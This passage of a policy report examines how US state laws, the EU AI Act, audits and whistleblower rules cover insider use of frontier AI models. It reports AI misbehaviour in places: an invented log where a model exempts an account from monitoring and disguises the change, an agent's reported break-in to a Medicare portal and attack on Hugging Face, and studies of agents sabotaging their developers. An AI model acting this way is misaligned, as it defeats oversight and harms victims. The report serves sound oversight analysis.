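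State attorneys general have a broader interest in OpenAI, because they supervise charities and a nonprofit controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure after it accepted conditions. Under those conditions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security questions. The chair of the Foundation's safety committee can also attend the company's board meetings as an observer. These terms give someone outside management a way to ask about staff misuse, and officials could go to court if OpenAI broke its commitments. The terms include no specific rule on recording how staff use models.

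Federal contracts come closer to a logging rule, and they bind both public and private companies. Defense contracts involving sensitive unclassified information normally require the contractor to keep audit logs and trace actions to individual users. A contractor that lies about its compliance to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, plus penalties. But the requirement applies only to systems that handle the government's information, so a developer can keep that information on separate machines and leave its research cluster outside the requirement.

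The government can also lose this leverage by refusing to buy. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let it be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with the company in August, that a divided appeals panel upheld the label in September, and that Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The dispute is about how the government may use Anthropic's models, not how Anthropic's staff use them.

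## What must be reported to governments about internal use and unauthorized access

Only some developers have disclosure duties under contracts or stock market listings. State laws on frontier AI apply to both public and private developers, and California's has been in force since January 2026. These laws require developers to send a state agency summaries of the risks of internal use and to report very serious incidents. None requires developers to hand over their usage records. An employee can misuse a restricted model, or even copy its weights, without the developer having to report it.

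### Who California's law covers, and what they must promise

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The definition doesn't depend on release, so it includes unreleased models and helpful-only versions of large ones. Most duties about internal use fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

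A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, and four of them are relevant to insiders:

- how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally";
- how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorized modification or transfer "by internal or external parties";
- what internal governance makes sure that staff follow these processes;
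- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use.

Only the item on weights mentions insiders directly. It covers an employee who copies or alters the weights, but not one who is allowed to use a model and asks it for something improper.

SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach, but neither California nor New York sets a minimum standard, as Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that neither state defines "extensively". A company could plausibly say that 30 researchers using a helpful-only model is not extensive use, although those researchers have the best opportunity to misuse it.

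SB 53 bans a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its own framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company's framework says that it logs all helpful-only sessions, and the company falsely claims to comply when it knows it doesn't, California's attorney general can sue. Unlike the fraud claim against SolarWinds, such a suit doesn't depend on investors.

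### The internal-use risk summary

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their frontier models. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and sends to Cal OES in writing. Developers submit these summaries through the same online portal as incident reports, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page.

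The summary is the only regular report about internal use that the law requires, and it could contain very little, because a developer only has to summarize the assessments it has made. A developer could truthfully write that it considers the risk from staff use low, without disclosing how many people used its strongest model or whether it kept a record of what they asked.

Three months is also a long time between summaries. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company from 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced it six weeks later, on 7 April. Under a quarterly schedule, the state could easily have received its first summary covering the model after that announcement.

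SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the incident reports that developers submit but not their internal-use summaries, though officials may well read those too. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. This secrecy is reasonable because a summary might describe weaknesses that a thief could use, but it prevents journalists and researchers from noticing when a company's account is implausible.

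The law's only record-keeping rule applies to the documents that developers publish. If a developer redacts one of these documents, it must keep the full version for five years. It can delete its usage records after 30 days, unless its own framework or another law requires otherwise.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

All frontier developers, not only the large ones, must report critical safety incidents to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering them. There are four kinds:

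1. unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration (removal) of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

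A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

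That last phrase excludes a good deal of insider misuse. A model's attack on a hospital network can count if the model acts on its own, but an attack that an employee directs step by step has human supervision and falls outside that part of the definition. The weapons category has no such condition, so it is the one most likely to apply to a malicious employee.

But even that category covers only incidents that have caused harm. Suppose an employee spends a night getting expert help with a pathogen from a helpful-only model, and the security team stops them the next morning. Nobody has been hurt, so the company would probably have no duty to tell the state, though most people would want officials to know.

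The law's faster deadline for emergencies doesn't solve this problem. A developer must notify a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if it discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the event must already count as a critical safety incident, and the first three kinds require some harm to have happened, so only the fourth can trigger the 24-hour rule before anyone is hurt.

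The invented log entry might fall under the fourth kind, since the model exempted one account from monitoring and disguised the change. It did so at the engineer's request, but the definition doesn't require the model to act on its own initiative. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise reporting it, though a less cautious one would argue that the engineer did the deceiving, or that exempting one account did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe.

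The legislature could have set a lower reporting threshold. The same act's whistleblower provisions count unauthorized access to weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property damage.

Under SB 53, only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no penalty if they ignore it.

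### How New York and Illinois differ

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Governor Kathy Hochul has signed the final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text is in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Illinois followed in July with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Both states use the same four kinds of incident as California.

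| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after deciding that an incident happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
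| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Internal-use summary | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

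The shorter deadlines apply only to qualifying events. They also start earlier, because a reasonable belief is enough to trigger them. But in all three states a company must first learn what happened, and it may never do so if it never reads its logs. A regulator could argue that a company "learned" the facts when its software raised an alert, even if an analyst then dismissed it. That argument is much weaker for a log entry that no person or software ever examined.

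According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, many of the Illinois duties, including the safety framework and a yearly independent audit, begin only in 2028. The sections on incidents and internal-use summaries have no such delay, so those duties appear to start when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's law could become much stronger because the new office can add reporting requirements if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. It could try to require notice of stolen weights even when nobody is hurt, or regular figures on how many staff can use helpful-only models. A developer might challenge a rule that demanded the logs themselves, but the office could ask for a great deal of other information without demanding them.

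New York's office can also share incident reports and internal-use summaries with other government bodies. California's provision on sharing mentions incident reports and employees' reports but not the summaries.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, while SB 53 has no such express limit. Developers can hardly keep a public model out of New York, but they might keep an internal one out by running it elsewhere and blocking staff in the state from using it.

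### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The EU's rules are broader than the state laws in some ways, but it is less clear that they apply to internal use. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. According to Delaney and colleagues, companies that sign the Code of Practice must also protect against insider threats, give the AI Office a description of how each model "has been used and is expected to be used", and report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.

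The argument over whether the act covers internal use is about the meaning of two phrases. The act applies to an AI system, meaning a model and the software around it, once a company has placed it on the market or "put it into service". Kwon and Casper point out that putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". On a natural reading, a company does this when it gives its staff a coding agent.

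The act's heaviest duties apply to models, but its provision on scope mentions models only in connection with placing them on the market. An unreleased model isn't on the market in the ordinary sense. Kwon and Casper address this by citing recital 97, part of the act's explanatory introduction, under which a model should count as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since staff nearly always reach a model through some system, most internal models would be covered.

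A developer could point out that the act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, as well as systems built and used solely for scientific research. It could also cite the exception in Recital 97 for models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Finally, it could point out that recitals help to interpret an EU law but don't create duties by themselves.

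Kwon and Casper have the better argument when staff use a coding agent to build the next commercial model, because that work is essential to a product. They also argue that developing commercial models doesn't count as scientific research under the act. A helpful-only model that a few researchers use for biology tests is a harder case, and leaving it out would be more dangerous. Delaney and colleagues are more cautious, saying only that the EU rules "arguably" address internal use.

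Even if the act applies, the AI Office may see little of what happens inside a company. Kwon and Casper explain that developers must submit detailed model reports when they place a model on the market. For a model used only internally, the office mainly receives the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its processes. The Code's duty to report serious incidents is more useful here because it applies throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases the model.

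### Three cases of insider misuse

The differences are easier to see with examples. In the first, an employee queries a helpful-only model after their permission has expired, and nothing else happens. In the second, an employee copies an unreleased model's weights onto a private drive, and the company recovers the drive before anyone is hurt. In the third, a chief executive secretly uses an unreleased model to plan a political campaign. (All three are invented.)

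| Must the company report it as an incident? | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee queries a restricted model without permission | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Employee copies weights and nobody is hurt | No | No | No | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Executive secretly uses a model for political advantage | No | No | No | Probably not |

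In the first case, the employee only sent text to a server and received text back, and never accessed the weights. The company may still have broken state law if its framework promised to block expired permissions, but California and New York don't require a company to report that it breached its framework. From 2028, the yearly audit report in Illinois will have to describe material breaches, and the company must send the state a redacted copy.

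In the second case, the theft of the weights does not count toward the $1 billion threshold, even though weights may be worth billions of dollars and the state laws count intangible property. The loss must come from the model helping with a weapon, acting without supervision or evading control, and here a person copied a file without the model doing anything. If the company is listed, it might have to tell its shareholders about the theft under the Form 8-K rule, but it would have no duty to tell any state's AI regulator.

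In the third case, the executive's plans might do enormous damage to a democracy without killing 50 people or destroying any property. The internal-use summary wouldn't necessarily mention them either, because it covers the same narrow list of catastrophes. These laws therefore do almost nothing about the danger Forethought describes in its work on AI-enabled coups, at least until someone is hurt.

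There are good reasons for a high reporting threshold. A developer with thousands of employees would have many expired permissions and misdirected queries, and a state office that received a report of each one would soon have the same problem with false alarms as a security team. A duty to report confirmed theft of weights would produce few reports, most of them worth reading.

Developers can also warn each other voluntarily. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information with each other about unauthorized access to frontier models, among other threats. There was little public detail about how they use the agreement. A company might be reluctant to tell its competitors that one of its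 executives is under suspicion.

### What an incident report contains

Even when an event qualifies, the state receives little evidence. In all three states, the reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use, so a developer could complete the form without attaching any log entries.

The three state laws also give officials no general power to enter a company or inspect its systems. The EU comes closer, because its officials can request additional documentation, but as Kwon and Casper note, they have to know what to ask for. Users and researchers may discover problems with a public model and complain about them, but officials normally depend on the company or an employee willing to talk to learn about problems with an internal one.

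Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it arrives. Copying this arrangement for AI would be expensive, and the inspectors would need their own safeguards against leaks. But it shows that a government can monitor a dangerous private activity directly when it considers the risk serious enough.

### The Medicare portal as a test

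In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

California's law was already in force, but OpenAI probably had no duty to report this breach under it, because the effects were minor and didn't amount to deaths, injuries or $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, the incident could qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The New York and Illinois laws use the same definition, so OpenAI probably wouldn't have had to report the breach under them either, and their 72-hour deadline wouldn't have mattered.

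A report might not have got to Australia anyway. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's law refers more loosely to "other governmental entities". Neither law requires a company to tell the victim, though the victim's own country may have rules about data breaches.

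This incident concerned an agent's behaviour, not misuse by an insider. If an employee had deliberately used a model to enter the same portal, the attack would have fit the definition even less, because a human would have supervised it.

### What regulators could ask for instead

Delaney and colleagues have written the most detailed proposal for better internal-use reports. Unlike most, it treats insiders as a separate threat. It organizes the evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation.

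| Heading | What a developer would tell the regulator about insiders |
|---|---|
| Means | How much more an internal model helps with weapons or hacking than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from staff |
| Motive | How the company vets people for high-risk jobs, how many people it flagged, and any violations of security rules |
| Opportunity | How many people have each kind of access, how many can use helpful-only versions, whether the company logs all interactions, and whether it searches the logs for anomalies |

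The figures under "opportunity" would be the most useful for overseeing usage records. Suppose a company reports that 60 people could use helpful-only models in March and 240 in June. A regulator could ask why the number rose without reading anyone's prompts. If the company also reports that it logs all interactions but doesn't analyse them, the regulator would know that the logs probably deter very little.

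Developers would send this material in a confidential annex, separate from their reporting on the models' behaviour, because a description of how a company catches insiders could help an insider avoid being caught. They would update the report within 14 days of any change that undermined their argument that internal use was safe, and at least every three months. These deadlines would fix the timing problem with Mythos Preview.

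The proposal has two weaknesses. It covers employees and contractors in general but does not address executives separately, although they could approve the annex themselves. A regulator should therefore ask who can switch off logging and which accounts are exempt. The proposal is also a voluntary guide, so a developer can ignore the insider section and still comply with state law. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that they go beyond current practice here, and justify it on safety grounds.

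*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) proposes a broader list of disclosures covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. The list includes roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are, and whether the company logs their interactions. The public would get high-level summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would get the sensitive details. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change.

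Charnock and colleagues recognize that developers may not want to disclose everything, so they prioritize four items: which worrying model behaviours the company monitors, how internal models differ in capability from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the work on training pipelines a human expert reviews. The list doesn't include who has access, so a developer that reported only these items might mention logging as a safeguard but would otherwise say little about the people using its models.

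Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders can't easily verify such reports, but they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can be used against a company later. They are probably right about outright lies, but their argument is weaker for omissions. They also warn that having to publish findings could discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely, and a company with no duty to review its logs can avoid finding problems by not reviewing them.

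California's officials could improve oversight without a new law. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) say the law lets companies design their own safeguards and gives government the power to verify their claims. They say California still needs to get better at evaluating models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also expect the system to be shaped for years by early decisions, such as how detailed companies' frameworks should be and how officials sort incoming reports.

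SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Kwon and Casper found no independent way for California or New York to check what developers submit, and the text of SB 53 supports that finding. The state can sue over a false statement, but it first needs a reason to think the statement is false. Cal OES could sensibly start by publishing a template for the internal-use summary, with questions about access, logging and exempt accounts. Developers might leave parts of it blank, but the office would then at least know which questions they had avoided.

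### Federal bills and preemption

The federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would require much more disclosure than the state laws. According to Kwon and Casper, developers of advanced AI would have to give the Department of Energy materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. The department could learn far more about an internal model from these materials than from a quarterly summary, but weights and training data don't record what an employee asked the model to do.

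The bill has a large gap in enforcement. Its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody. A company that kept its strongest model for internal use would break the duty to cooperate, but the government would have no release to block. The department would also have to know the model existed before it could ask for it.

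Senators blocked a separate bill on AI safety reviews on 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published its own federal framework in October. For now, the binding US requirements for developers to report on internal use come mainly from the states.

Congress could change that by overriding, or preempting, state law. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. The contract exception could matter for models built for national security agencies.

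Each state can also let developers follow federal incident rules instead of its own, provided that the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. New York would still require a copy of every incident report, and Illinois would accept only a federal system that included independent audits. California has no such conditions, so its officials could stop hearing about incidents that developers now report to them directly. A federal law that barred states from regulating frontier developers would end all of these protections, even if Congress created no reporting duty to replace them.

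## Independent safety audits and their access to internal records

State officials have no general power to inspect a developer's systems, but an independent auditor with access to internal records could do some of that checking for them. Illinois will require large developers to hire one every year from 2028, and the White House Accord also includes a commitment to an outside auditor or evaluator. Several developers have already let outside researchers into their offices, though mainly to study how models behave.

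### Evaluations, compliance reviews and audits

An evaluation tests a model, for example by measuring how much it would help someone make a pathogen. Evaluators need the model but rarely need records of how staff use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks also depend on a company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Evaluators can't check that coverage by testing a finished model.

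A compliance review checks whether a company does what it promised in its safety framework. If the company promised to log all use of helpful-only models, the reviewer needs to see at least a sample of the log.

In an audit, an outsider applies a defined standard and signs an opinion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) explains that audits usually concern legal duties, follow more formal procedures and give more assurance than reviews. An auditor needs usage records if the standard covers staff use. But in September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that nobody had yet set a standard for a rigorous audit of frontier AI.

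A company can pass a compliance review with a weak framework. For example, a developer that never promised to log staff use could keep no log and still comply. Judging whether the framework is good enough takes a separate adequacy review.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the only one of the three states with frontier AI laws to require an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The table summarizes the text published by the Illinois General Assembly.

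| | What the act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Demonstrated ability, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety | Whether auditors need a licence |
| Independence | Neither side has a financial interest in the other, and pay doesn't depend on the result | What counts as a "financial interest", and whether the auditor can sell the developer other services |
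| Access | All materials "reasonably necessary", including full versions of redacted publications | Whether auditors can interview staff |
| Secrecy | The developer can make auditors work on its premises and restrict notes and copies | Who settles disputes about these limits |
| Report | A signed report on compliance, material deviations, internal controls, conflicts of interest and the information reviewed | When the auditor must finish |
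| Publication | A summary and a redacted report online within 30 days of receiving the report | How much the developer can justify redacting |
| State | The emergency management agency and attorney general get the redacted report | Whether they can ever demand the full one |

The act also doesn't specify who inside the company chooses the auditor. At a listed company, independent directors hire the financial auditor, but a chief executive could hire the safety auditor and negotiate what that auditor sees. A developer that wanted a credible audit would have its board choose the safety auditor.

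### Whether the Illinois audit reaches staff use

Illinois auditors will check compliance with one section of the act, which covers the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. Incident reporting is in a different section, although the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to incidents.

As in California, the framework must also cover insider threats to unreleased weights and catastrophic risk from internal use. The auditor's access to usage records therefore depends heavily on the framework's wording. If the company promises that an analyst will review every helpful-only session, the auditor can hardly confirm this without seeing records of the sessions and reviews. But if the company promises only "appropriate controls", a lenient auditor might just read the policy.

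A stricter auditor has another reason to ask for the records, because the act requires the report to include a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls. But the audit would probably not cover a chief executive's use of a model to plan a political campaign, since the framework concerns catastrophic risk.

### How much access the main proposals would give

Homewood and colleagues describe voluntary reviews at three levels of ambition. In the minimalist version, one of the Big Four accounting firms reads documents such as organization charts. The company announces only that a review took place, so outsiders would learn almost nothing about how staff use its models.

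The more ambitious version adds internal reports, staff interviews and an AI evaluation firm. Interviews could be useful because an analyst might admit that nobody reads the log. Only the comprehensive version includes technical sources such as monitoring systems and code, which an auditor needs to check whether anyone reads the log. Homewood and colleagues also recommend turning a vague framework into specific controls and testing each one. For example, a promise to manage insider risk might become a rule that every helpful-only permission expires after 14 days.

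*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column below applies the paper's description of each level to staff use.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What it could show about staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Whether a policy exists |
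| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Computing records, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, wider interviews | Whether staff follow the policy in the areas sampled |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with detailed logs and full accounts of computing power | Most concealment, including large secret computing jobs |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams | Even fairly small secret jobs and models with their safeguards removed |

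A level 2 audit would probably miss the hypothetical chief executive who ran a helpful-only model on 512 chips for three weekends, because auditors at that level assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A level 3 audit might also miss the job, which used about 0.1% of the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues designed only level 4 to catch small hidden jobs.

The paper recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, it said levels 3 and 4 might become possible during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. Its cost estimates are very uncertain. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, two organizations that evaluate AI models and might do some of the audits, so these contributors have an interest in the idea.

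Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing a company's best-behaved product and treating it as typical. SOC 2 reports that cover only customer products can lead to the same mistake, because a developer may also run internal research models and staff tools with broader permissions.

### What outside reviewers have seen so far

METR has done much of the published audit work. Its list of reviews includes an October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on whether its models might sabotage the company. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first level 1 audits. The list also includes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

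Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then took part in a broader pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR studied whether agents used inside the companies might work against those companies, but did not study human misuse.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private evidence METR used: five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore had more evidence than the public, but Anthropic wrote most of it.

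METR gained much closer access in October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six people had company equipment and workspace. METR published two results on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

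METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could state its main conclusions and say which important evidence was missing, but readers have to trust METR's judgment of the redacted evidence.

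The private access still mattered because the private report differed from the public one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. An auditor who compared public and private statements about staff monitoring might find similar differences.

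OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, partly investigating whether models try to subvert controls during internal deployment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests.

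Apollo Research may come across human misuse, because its agreed access includes monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems have flagged. But publishing it could be difficult. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a condition that bars Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that an executive had switched off logging, OpenAI could refuse to confirm this. Apollo could then disclose the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but it couldn't publish the engineer's account without other evidence.

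Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but says it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay with a fixed limit is sensible for a flaw that lets staff bypass the log.

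### Testing a staff log without taking secrets away

Suppose a company promises that an analyst will compare every helpful-only session with its permission within one working day. The company recorded 900 such sessions last quarter and doesn't want outsiders to copy its prompts. (The example is invented.) The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. **Freeze the list.** The company exports the time, permission and review time of each session, with codes in place of names and no prompts. It gives the auditor a hash of the list, which would reveal any later change.
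2. **Watch a query.** The auditor writes a query, and a company engineer runs it while the auditor watches. It shows that analysts reviewed 862 sessions on time, 31 late and 7 never.
3. **Draw a sample.** The auditor picks 60 sessions at random only after the company has frozen the list, so nobody can tidy up those reviews in advance.
4. **Read redacted text.** The company replaces project names and technical settings with labels. The auditor can still check whether a session allowed for biology tests was really about biology.
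5. **Check the redactions.** In a reading room on the company's premises, the auditor reads 20 of the 60 originals, again chosen at random. If the company had used redactions to hide misuse in six of them, the auditor would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one.

The auditor leaves with the counts and conclusions but no prompts. Homewood and colleagues suggest further protections used in other sensitive industries, such as escorting reviewers, checking documents in and out, and recording which files each reviewer opens. These restrictions reduce accountability, because another auditor can't recheck work that left no notes. To allow rechecking, the company could keep the auditor's notes in a sealed file on its premises.

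Replacing names with codes can also keep the auditor from seeing whether all seven unreviewed sessions belong to one vice president, so the list should show each person's seniority and use the same code for all their sessions. The auditor should arrange some test sessions beforehand, as an internal auditor would. If the query doesn't find them, the engineer may be searching an incomplete copy of the log.

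Software could reduce how much the auditor has to read. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can run the auditor's code on the company's data without revealing the data to the auditor or the code to the company. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested this with a tool called PySyft, though only on small systems outside normal production. An AI model could also read all 900 sessions and report only those that seem to break the rules. The auditor would need to test that model with planted violations, especially if the company had supplied it.

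If the company refuses to show any text, the auditor can still report how many reviews were late, but not whether the analysts made sensible decisions. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company denies access without a good reason, as financial auditing standards already provide.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Financial auditors have much more experience examining secret records than AI auditors do, and they still miss serious fraud. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their revenue. AI auditors could easily be in the same position, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. The Illinois ban on tying auditors' pay to the result of an audit doesn't remove that dependence.

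One remedy is to take the choice of auditor away from the company. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop developers from choosing the most lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would go further at level 3 and require someone other than the audited company to pay.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to check Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to AI company staff, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those staff. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time. This is a stronger objection to comparing METR with bank supervisors, who are backed by a government. METR has contradicted Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence,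 but METR hasn't yet had to report misconduct by an Anthropic executive.

Qualified auditors are scarce too. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise matching every role on the development team. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. That money could pay to train many evaluators, but such a large commercial partnership also gives Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

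The shortage matters less for tests of staff logs, which are mostly ordinary audit work. For reviews that need expertise in both compliance and frontier AI, Homewood and colleagues favour pairing an accounting firm with an evaluation firm, because each has little experience in the other's specialty.

Even a competent, independent auditor can give false reassurance. The public tends to think a clean audit rules out fraud, but auditors promise much less, a mismatch accountants call the "expectations gap." In Illinois, a developer could truthfully publish a finding of substantial compliance even if no one had read a single staff prompt. Readers should therefore first check whether the required description of what the auditor reviewed includes usage records and executives' accounts.

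## Whistleblower channels as a route around internal reviewers

Whistleblower channels matter because usage records are secret, and the few people who read them work for the company, sometimes for the executive whose use they are checking. An employee who notices that somebody has hidden an executive's sessions could use such a channel to tell an outsider without waiting for an audit.

Outsiders find it hard to get such records. California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. An insider could at least tell investigators which records exist.

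### What California's law protects

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, added whistleblower rules to the state's labor code. They mainly protect a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a court could read this definition to cover only a few members of the safety team or most people with security duties. The definition excludes contractors, although developers often hire them to red-team models.

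A developer may not punish a covered employee, or use a contract to silence one, for disclosing information that the employee has reasonable cause to believe shows either of two things:

1. the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk; or
2. the developer has broken SB 53's other rules, for example by ignoring its own safety framework.

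The employee can report the problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it.

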